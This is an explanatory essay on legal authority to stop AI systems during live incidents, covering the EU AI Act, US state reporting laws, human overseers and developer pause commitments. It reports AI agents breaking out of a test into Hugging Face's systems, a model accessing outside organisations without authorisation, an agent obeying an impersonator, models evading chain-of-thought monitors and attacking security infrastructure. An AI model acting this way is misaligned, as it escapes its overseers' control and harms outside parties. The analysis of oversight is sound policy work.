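# Who has authority to intervene during an AI incident: roles and powers under platform and AI law

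## What it means to have authority to intervene

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. Often the harm is over before anyone notices, but an incident is live if the harm is still going on and someone could reduce it by stepping in. Who may stop the system, and who is able to, then matters. Part of the answer is in statutes written for AI, such as the European Union's AI Act. Much of the rest is in the rules for online platforms and in older laws, such as those on product safety and exports, that governments have used for this purpose. A stop here means any act that interrupts a system, a service or one use of it, from pausing a single function to shutting everything down.

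In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to withdraw two of its models from all users. In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected and shut out OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test. The legal scholar Oren Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that neither intervention relied on a regime made for AI, since the first was a trade measure and the second was a private firm defending its own computers.

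### Duty, power, capacity and accountability

Someone who "has authority" over a system may have a duty to act, the power to order or carry out a stop, the technical ability to do it, or accountability for the result. People often have one of these without the others.

A duty is something the law requires a party to do. Suppose a firm sells an employer software for sorting job applications, and the employer runs it on its own servers. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists this kind of software as an example of a high-risk use. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, the firm will have to correct, disable or withdraw a system that breaks them. But its engineers may have no login to the employer's servers and no contractual right to demand one. The firm would then need the employer's help to carry out its duty.

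A power is the legal ability to order or carry out a stop that others must accept. Under US workplace safety law, a federal court can order a halt to an operation that puts workers in imminent danger, including a chemical plant. The court has this power, but it depends on the plant's operators for the capacity to carry out the shutdown. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, and an abrupt halt can itself cause a dangerous release. Perez explains that the court's order therefore may not exclude the people needed to bring the plant down "in a safe and orderly manner".

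Capacity is the technical ability to stop a system, with or without the right to do so. Perez recounts a documented case in which a stranger with no legal power over an AI agent changed his display name to match its owner's and gave it instructions. The agent checked only the name and the tone of the conversation, then shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges.

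Accountability means having to answer afterwards to a court, a regulator or an employer. The researchers Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang coined "liability sponge" for a human who takes the blame for a machine without controlling it. An example is a night-shift worker whose job description includes "supervising" an automated system but who has no means of overriding it.

Even a person who has both the power and the capacity to intervene may not do so. Just before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Anyone present was free to press the marked stop button beside him, but riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign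 reminding riders to use the buttons. The button was also there when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, and that time someone stopped the escalator within about two minutes. Two incidents with different bystanders don't show much about whether the campaign worked.

Every rider could press the button, but none had a duty to. Assigning that duty might not have been enough, because a law can give one person all four elements and that person may still not stop the activity. Airline pilots have the duty, the power and the controls, and they answer for the outcome. When an approach to landing is unstable, the rules require the crew to abandon it and go around. Crews do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to figures that Perez takes from a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project.

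### Bodies, roles and people

Laws differ in how precisely they identify who is supposed to act. Some name a body. The AI Act, for example, leaves each EU country to designate a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products, including AI systems. Other laws name a role, as US process-safety rules do when they assign the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant to "qualified operators". California's refinery rules, which the state rewrote after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, are more detailed. Under them, any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

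A named person is the individual who holds the role at a given hour. Names change too often to be written into a statute, so they usually appear on a shift rota or in a company's incident plan. The difference matters most at night and at weekends, when a regulator still holds its powers but may have no one answering the phone.

### An example: the ambulance service

Suppose that at 02:00 on a Saturday, an AI agent that triages emergency calls for an ambulance service starts downgrading urgent ones. (An agent is an AI system that can use tools and take actions with little human involvement.) It ranks a call about heart attack symptoms below one about a sprained ankle. One firm made the underlying model, a second built the agent, and a third hosts it. No alarm has gone off, but a dispatcher has noticed that the queue looks wrong.

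Under the AI Act, the ambulance service is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The firm that built the agent is the provider of the system. The firm behind the model is the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks and that other firms build on. The Act has no category for a company that only hosts someone else's system, although such a company may be able to turn it off fastest.

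Each organization can stop something different. The ambulance service can disconnect the agent and go back to sorting calls by hand, if enough staff are on shift. The agent firm can disable the agent, or restore last week's version, for every customer at once. The model firm can cut off the agent firm's access, which would also take down whatever else the agent firm sells on that model. The host can suspend the servers, though it probably knows the least about what is running on them.

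Regulators and courts are outside this chain. Which regulator is responsible depends on corporate ownership. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, exclusive competence over most AI systems built on a model from the same provider or corporate group. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes this as a significant expansion of the Office's powers.

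In the ambulance example, the model and the agent come from unrelated firms, so a national authority would supervise. If the model firm had bought the agent firm on the Friday, the AI Office would supervise the agent firm, but the national authority would still supervise the ambulance service. This is because the Office's exclusive competence covers a deployer only when the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group.

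When someone builds an AI system into a very large online platform (one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU), the AI Office is the exclusive supervisor of that system under the AI Act. The Commission also enforces most of the platform rules. A court generally acts only after somebody brings a case.

Perez argues that agentic AI separates these abilities more than older technologies did. Whoever has legal authority to halt a system may lack the technical capacity to do so. Whoever is best placed to see the danger may have neither, and whoever profits from the system may have no incentive to interrupt it. The ambulance example fits fairly well. The national authority would have to act through one of the firms, and the dispatcher who spotted the problem may not be allowed to change the settings. The agent firm will be reluctant to cut off every customer because one customer's queue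 looks unusual.

### Perez's four questions

To compare ways of stopping dangerous technologies, Perez asks four questions of each.

**What can be stopped?** Perez calls this the question of technical affordances, which covers where a stop is possible, how fast it works and what damage it may do. An escalator simply stops, but if someone cuts off the ambulance agent without warning, new calls arrive unsorted, and the calls it has already downgraded stay downgraded until a person reviews the queue. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, which has to be shut down in sequence, and notes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent.

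Interruption authority covers who may stop a system, under what conditions, and how that authority can be contested. On a railway, this authority is spread among several people. A passenger can raise the alarm, but drivers and controllers have to check it and take account of the other trains on the line.

**What evidence justifies a stop?** Process plants set thresholds in advance and begin a shutdown when a measured value crosses one. The ambulance agent is harder to judge because any single downgraded call might be correct. The fault shows up only across many calls, and by then some patients have waited too long. Perez describes the same difficulty with an assistant that drifts from its task one reasonable step at a time. For agentic AI in general, he finds that regulated firms mostly judge for themselves whether the evidence is sufficient.

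**Whose knowledge counts?** Anyone can see that a man is caught in an escalator, but people may disagree about whether an AI agent is failing. In an ambulance control room, a dispatcher with twenty years' experience might say the agent's priorities are wrong, while an engineer at the company that supplies it says every dashboard indicator is normal. If only the engineer's view counts under the rules, the agent keeps running.

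The questions are a good checklist, but one conclusion Perez draws from them needs qualifying. He writes that the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but that none of them can stop all of it. This is true of the system as a whole, but one party can sometimes stop the harm to a particular group of people. If the ambulance service disconnects the agent, the agent can no longer give the service's callers the wrong priority, and the service needs nobody's cooperation to do this. A second ambulance service that uses the same agent is still exposed, and only the firms further up the chain can help it.

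The second question also covers only who *may* stop a system, not who *must*. At Davis station, for example, everybody was allowed to press the button. Perez discusses duties and liability elsewhere, and he proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agentic system at each point where it can be halted. But for a live incident, it seems best to ask about duty early and separately from power.

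### Which laws apply, and from when

Several duties in the AI Act would matter to the ambulance service, including human oversight, corrective action by providers and suspension by deployers. As of December 2026, none of these applies yet. Many web pages still say the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2026, which was the original date for most of them but is now wrong.

The European Union's amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out the requirements for them. These sections will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. The legislators said they postponed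 the sections because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The delay covers only part of the Act. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the existing prohibitions and the duties on general-purpose models continue to apply, and most transparency duties still apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which reflects the changes, lists the main milestones up to 2 August 2028.

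New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Law | Main subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Personal data | 25 May 2018 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines | 17 February 2024 in full; 2023 for the first very large platforms |
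| UK Online Safety Act | User-to-user and search services | In stages; illegal-content duties from 17 March 2025 |
| EU AI Act, prohibitions | Banned practices | 2 February 2025; ban on AI-made non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, model rules | General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general date | Most transparency duties, market surveillance | 2 August 2026 |
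| EU AI Act, Annex III | High-risk uses | **2 December 2027** (before the Omnibus: 2 August 2026) |
| EU AI Act, Annex I | High-risk AI in regulated products | **2 August 2028** (before the Omnibus: 2 August 2027) |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | AI in general | 22 January 2026 |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | AI in general | 1 March 2026, with grace periods |
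| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 1 January 2027 |

Annex III includes systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending ambulances, so the December 2027 date applies to the ambulance example. The date may be later for an agent already in use. Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act applies to older high-risk systems only once their design changes significantly. A single lawful sale before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so a publicly run ambulance service and its supplier could have until then.

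Regulators' powers are less clear. The Act's chapter on market surveillance still applies from 2 August 2026. According to recital 156 (as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), authorities may take measures against any AI system that presents a risk, including the majority that have no specific requirements to meet. Read alone, that would give a national authority power over the ambulance agent well before most of the agent firm's duties begin. But the exemption in Article 111(2) covers the whole Act apart from the prohibitions, and its wording does not settle whether a regulator can use the Act's powers against the operator of an older high-risk system in the meantime.

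## Reporting an incident: who must be told, and how soon

A regulator must know that something is wrong before it can use its powers over the ambulance agent, so AI laws require companies to report some incidents to a public authority. Each law sets its own threshold for reporting, and those in the EU and the American states differ greatly.

### What counts as a reportable incident

The AI Act's term is "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), this means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

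- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Only harm that has already happened counts, so nobody has to report a near miss. The definition is otherwise broad, since one death is enough even if the system contributed to it only indirectly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which industry has criticised because companies have to build their reporting procedures around them.

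The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft in late September 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Hunton, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime. The final wording may differ, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

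The American term is "critical safety incident". California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define it identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. These laws bind only the developers of frontier models, which SB 53 defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Four kinds of event qualify:

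- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), or their alteration or theft, if death or injury results
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it

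Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed.

Suppose a patient dies because the ambulance agent ranked his call too low. Under EU law, that is a serious incident. In California, the firm that built the agent would have nothing to report, because it did not train a frontier model. California's law might cover the firm that trained the underlying model, but ranking a call too low is not obviously a "loss of control".

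The Hugging Face intrusion is a harder case. It caused no deaths or injuries, so Arnold and Llerena test it against the deception category. OpenAI's agents may have deceived their developer, or they may just have used every available means to solve the task. The test was designed to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, so it probably wasn't "designed to elicit" an attack on a real company. The catastrophic-risk element is the hardest to meet, because the damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under the state laws. They object that officials often need the information in a report to tell whether an incident involved deception or greater risk.

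*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the same incident was reportable in the EU, but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about it. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office still knew of that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported.

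### Who reports to whom

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or the AI Office for systems it alone supervises | Immediately on finding a likely causal link. At the latest, 10 days after awareness for a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 15 days for the rest |
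| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | The provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Model providers that have signed it | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
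| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developer | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

(A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. Vietnam's AI law also has incident rules.)

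It is unclear whether Article 73, which covers incident reporting, applies yet. The Omnibus did not change its start date, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. When the legislators agreed on the delay, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the postponed rules. That seems the better reading, because a provider can hardly be required to report on a category of system that has no legal effect yet.

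Article 55, which already applies, covers models with "systemic risk", the most capable class, but sets no deadline in days. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that choose to sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike Article 3(49), the Code also lists cybersecurity breaches separately. The Commission has published a reporting template for these models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, filing a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

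Providers normally report an incident to the national authority in the country where it happened. The Omnibus also changed where some reports go, so that providers report to the AI Office instead when it is the exclusive supervisor. Under the new Article 75(1a), the Office must then pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a patient dies in Lyon and the provider's representative is in Dublin, the Office must inform the Irish authority, but the paragraph does not mention the French one.

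### When the clock starts

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report a serious incident immediately once it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, suspicion is enough. The provider must also report within 2, 10 or 15 days of the moment when it "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. A provider that establishes the link earlier may not wait for the deadline.

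Suppose the ambulance incident happens in 2028, with a new agent to which the Act fully applies. Suppose also that the agent isn't a medical device. (For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations and leaves deaths to the medical-device rules.)

- **Saturday, 02:00.** The agent starts downgrading urgent calls. This is a malfunction, but it has harmed nobody, so there is nothing to report.
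- **02:40.** The dispatcher sees that the queue looks wrong and tells her supervisor. There is still no serious incident.
- **03:25.** A crew reaches the man with heart attack symptoms and finds him dead. If the delay contributed to his death, this is now a serious incident, but nobody has made the connection.
- **04:15.** The supervisor compares the call log with the queue and suspects the agent. The ambulance service must now inform the agent firm immediately, and then the authority. The agent firm's ten days may also start here, before anyone at the firm has read the message, depending on what "where applicable" means.
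- **05:30.** The agent firm's on-call engineer finds similar rankings at two other customers. The firm now has its own suspicion and must report immediately. Article 73 allows it to send an incomplete report first and the rest later.
- **Monday, 09:00.** Someone at the authority opens the report, if the authority has no weekend cover.

The ten-day limit expires on the second Tuesday. The authority then has seven days, until the third Tuesday, to take appropriate measures. If the service takes 400 calls a day and nobody has disconnected the agent, the agent will have ranked about 6,800 more calls by then.

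If the man had survived with serious harm, the limit would have been 15 days. The two-day limit would apply only if this were a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which is doubtful because staff can re-sort the queue by hand. Even that limit would probably run until Tuesday, because under the EU's general rules on time limits, a period of two days or more must include at least two working days.

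Article 73 also requires the agent firm to investigate and take corrective action without delay. But until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Switching the agent off is probably safe, since that isn't an investigation. Trying out fixes on the live system is riskier, and the firm should save a copy of the faulty version before restoring last week's version. Once it has informed the authority, the firm doesn't have to wait for approval.

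### Whether a report leads to a stop

The European Commission says Article 73 is meant to detect risks early, ensure accountability, "enable quick action" and build public trust. A report can help stop an incident only if it arrives while the harm is still going on and the recipient understands it and can act on it.

Reports usually come too late to help stop an incident. The ambulance dispatcher had good reason to want the agent disconnected at 02:40, about an hour and a half before any reporting duty arose. In the Hugging Face incident, no report from OpenAI could have arrived in time because, according to Perez, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents only four days after Hugging Face had stopped it. California's 24-hour rule is better suited to a live incident, since it applies when there is an imminent risk to life. However, the event must first qualify as a critical safety incident,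 and three of the four categories require that someone has already been harmed.

Reports may also contain too little information. According to Arnold and Llerena, existing laws require little more than the date of the event and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's voluntary summary left unanswered, such as how long detection took and whether any of the harm was ongoing. An official deciding whether to order a stop would need to know if harm was ongoing.

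The AI Office had a similar problem. In October 2026, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed press reports that the Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and had sent them formal requests for information. The requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. It was still asking these questions months after the intrusion had ended.

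Some bodies that receive incident reports have no power to stop an AI system. Perez finds that US state AI laws create duties to report, assess or disclose, but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system. California's Office of Emergency Services can receive a report under SB 53, but cannot halt a model under that law. Arnold and Llerena argue that if a report "sits inside a state agency with limited authority", society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. They add that states often lack the expertise and resources to deal with national-security risks, and that some state laws limit what agencies can share from assessments of companies' internal AI use. EU market surveillance authorities are better placed because they can order a company to correct or withdraw a system.

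*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes connecting the two steps directly by letting the government agency in charge of incidents also coordinate an emergency containment. This is meant only for the most extreme threats to national security, so it wouldn't help the ambulance service.

Arnold and Llerena want more reporting, mainly because governments know far less about these systems than the companies do and can learn from real incidents. But they would give companies more time to report events like the Hugging Face intrusion, so that staff can deal with the problem first. In urgent cases, companies could send a simple notice first and the details later. Governments can still learn from a report that arrives after the harm has ended.

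*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats a reporting system's goal and what happens after a report as separate design choices. Voluntary sharing has produced little to learn from. According to a note from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, companies are among the best placed to catalogue incidents but, eight years after the project began, are not sharing them as its founders had hoped.

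The stronger case for these duties is that they help with learning and early warning. In the ambulance example, a report adds little for the agent's own users, because they or the agent firm can act sooner than any regulator. But it could matter a great deal if the fault lies in the underlying model and a rival firm in another country has built a different agent on the same model, because neither firm would see the other's incidents. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, so the Commission could notice the pattern if someone there compares the reports.

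## Stopping a system from inside: overseers, deployers and providers

Regulators usually hear of an incident late, so the people and firms already running the system have the first chance to stop it. The AI Act gives roles to the provider, the deployer and the human overseer, who watches the system at work. These roles are part of the high-risk rules, so they start in December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate commitments, some of which already apply.

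### Who may stop a high-risk system, and who must

| Party | Trigger | Who judges | What the party can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human overseer (Articles 14 and 26(2)) | None set in the Act | The overseer, on the spot | Whatever the stop control reaches |
| Deployer (Article 26(5)) | Reason to consider that the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed | The deployer | Its own use of the system |
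| Provider (Article 20) | Reason to consider that the system does not conform to the Act | The provider | Every copy it hosts; copies on customers' servers only with their help |

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse individual outputs. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

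Neither article requires the overseer to intervene, because the AI Act places the duties on the provider and the deployer. If a dispatcher sees the ambulance queue go wrong and does nothing, her employer may discipline her, but she hasn't broken the Act.

Perez lists the questions that the button rule leaves open: who may use the button, when they may use it, what counts as a safe state, how to handle a system that resists being stopped, and who is responsible if nobody acts in time. For the ambulance agent, a safe state would presumably mean that new calls go straight to a human queue and that staff get a list of every call the agent has ranked that night.

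Article 14 blocks action by default for one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, even if nobody has noticed an error. EU or national law can lift this requirement for the police and border authorities, who are among the most likely users.

The deployer must suspend use of the system if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The Act uses the definition of risk from EU product law, which is a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt and the deployer doesn't know the cause.

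In the ambulance example, the duty to suspend could therefore arise well before the duty to report a serious incident. At 02:40 the dispatcher sees that the queue looks wrong. It is debatable whether that already gives the ambulance service "reason to consider" that the agent is dangerous, but a few more misranked calls would surely be enough.

The provider has more options. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to consider that its system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. If the provider learns that the system presents a risk, the article requires it to investigate the causes and inform the authorities, but does not mention stopping the system. A provider that accepts that its system is endangering people but maintains that it meets every requirement could therefore have no duty under Article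 20 to stop it.

This gap is probably narrow in practice. A system that endangers people will often also have failed the Act's requirements on accuracy or risk management, and Article 73 requires corrective action after a serious incident. But determining whether a system conforms takes time, and the provider, which can reach every customer, has to make that judgment about its own system.

The choice of measure also matters in a live incident. Under the Act's definitions, withdrawing a system keeps further copies off the market but does not help customers who already have one. A recall includes taking a system out of service or disabling it for deployers who are already using it. At 04:15, the ambulance service needs the agent firm to disable the agent or restore a working version, so a withdrawal would not be enough.

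### When the provider's duties move to another firm

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a firm becomes the provider of a system it did not build if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. The firm then replaces the original provider of that system and takes over the duty to correct or disable it.

If the ambulance service had bought a general office assistant and set it to rank emergency calls, the service would have become the provider. It could still disconnect the assistant, but it couldn't repair it or restore an earlier version, because it would have neither the code nor the servers. A reseller would be in a worse position if it sold the agent under its own brand to thirty ambulance services while the original firm kept hosting it. The reseller would have the duty to disable the agent for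 all thirty, but only the original firm would be able to do so.

The original firm must cooperate with the new provider. Since the Omnibus amended the article, this expressly includes supplying documentation, known failure modes and targeted technical access, for example for testing. The list doesn't include stopping a live system. The general duty to give "reasonably expected technical access" may cover this, but an incident is a bad time to settle the question. If the original firm has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, it has no duty to cooperate.

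A contract could close most of this gap. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components, covering the technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply. A careful buyer would add a contact who can be reached at night, a response time and a right to have the system disabled on request. The AI Office may recommend model terms, which would be a good place for such a clause.

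It can also be unclear whether the duties have moved. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that AI systems change frequently. It reported in June that the AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain. Similarly, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, found that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines make clear who must ensure compliance when a firm modifies an underlying general-purpose model too slightly to create a new one.

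A firm that builds on someone else's model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) if it thinks the model's developer has broken the rules. A complaint may lead to an investigation, but filing one does not interrupt the model.

### Is a competent overseer with a stop button enough?

There is a good case for relying on the overseer, who is already watching, needs nobody's permission and can act in seconds. But relying on her works only if she notices that something is wrong, understands that the system is at fault, is willing to halt it, and has a control that ends the harm. If each condition had a 90% chance of being met, independently of the others, all four would be met only about two-thirds of the time.

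People are more likely to miss a problem when a machine is supposed to flag it for them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it caught 59% of those events, while students without an aid caught 97% of the same events. This was a laboratory task with students, but the unaided group provides a clear baseline.

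Some faults can't be seen in any single case. To test this, in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The professionals followed a discriminatory system's advice as readily as a fair one's.

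AI companies increasingly rely on software to watch for patterns that a person would miss, though it can miss things too. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reported that this model was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

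Even a careful overseer may trust the machine over her own judgement. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). Forty-four doctors who had taken a course on using AI each worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others.

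These doctors had roughly what Article 26(2) requires: competence, training, and the authority to disagree. Long experience seems to help more. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

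Both medical studies compare people who got bad advice with people who got good advice, so the gaps they report include the loss of useful help as well as the damage done by errors. The studies therefore probably overstate how much a faulty system degrades an expert's own judgement, but they still give reason to doubt that a trained overseer will catch the fault.

Willingness is harder to test in a laboratory. The pilots who continue unstable approaches have all the competence the AI Act could require, and going around is a routine manoeuvre. A dispatcher who halts the agent leaves her colleagues to sort calls by hand on a Saturday night, and she'll have to explain herself if the agent turns out to have been right. Article 26(2) requires "necessary support" for overseers. A deployer could read that to include backing someone who, in good faith, stops a system that was working properly, but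 the text leaves this open.

Whether the control ends the harm depends on the system. The ambulance agent would stay disconnected, but a more capable agent might look for a way round a restriction, and models differ greatly in how often they try. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test built after the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents faced very hard hacking exercises and could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and in another test it never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused one of its actions.

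An overseer with a stop button is therefore a reasonable safeguard where one person can see the fault, the button disconnects the whole system and staff can take over the work. In other cases, overseers seem most likely to fail at noticing or understanding the fault, and the training that the Act prescribes doesn't reliably prevent this. It would be better to make some of the decisions in advance. The ambulance service could set the agent to pause whenever the share of calls it downgrades moves outside the normal range, and to restart only after a person has checked the queue.

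### Commitments by model developers

OpenAI has adopted a rule of this sort for its own research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Those teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

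This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas under Article 20 a provider needs a reason to stop. OpenAI's rule is also slower than it sounds. The company aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the monitor flagging a concern, so the two periods together could last an hour, which is a long time for an agent that can write and run its own code. Still, the rule sets a definite limit, and identifiable people are responsible for responding.

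The EU's Code of Practice sets no such time limit. Measure 4.2, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, signatories must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". They must also add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding.

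The commitment covers development and use as well as release, so it applies to models not yet released to customers. This is useful because the summer's break-ins came from models under test. A signatory may also have to revisit its risk assessment after a near miss, although the AI Act doesn't count near misses as serious incidents.

But the developer sets the risk limit and decides whether the model has crossed it. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, each signatory sets its own measurable tiers of risk, defined mostly by what a model can do, and applies a safety margin. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that does not sign the Code may show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. However, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026.

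Most of the detail is in the frameworks that companies write for themselves, which mainly cover what must happen before a model is trained further or released. They give less guidance on models already in use.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Some commitments in the policy apply only when Anthropic is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

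The policy used to be firmer. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2025, Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels whenever a model needed safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately. A LessWrong commenter discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) replies in effect that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. That is true, but being free to pause is not a commitment that outsiders can hold the company to.

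Anthropic's argument has some force when applied to the pace of the industry, but it is much weaker in a live incident. If a company's own agents are inside someone else's servers, stopping them reduces the harm whatever its competitors do. The company would lose hours or days, but not its competitive position. A developer could promise unconditionally to halt a model that is causing serious harm without also promising to halt development even if its competitors continue.

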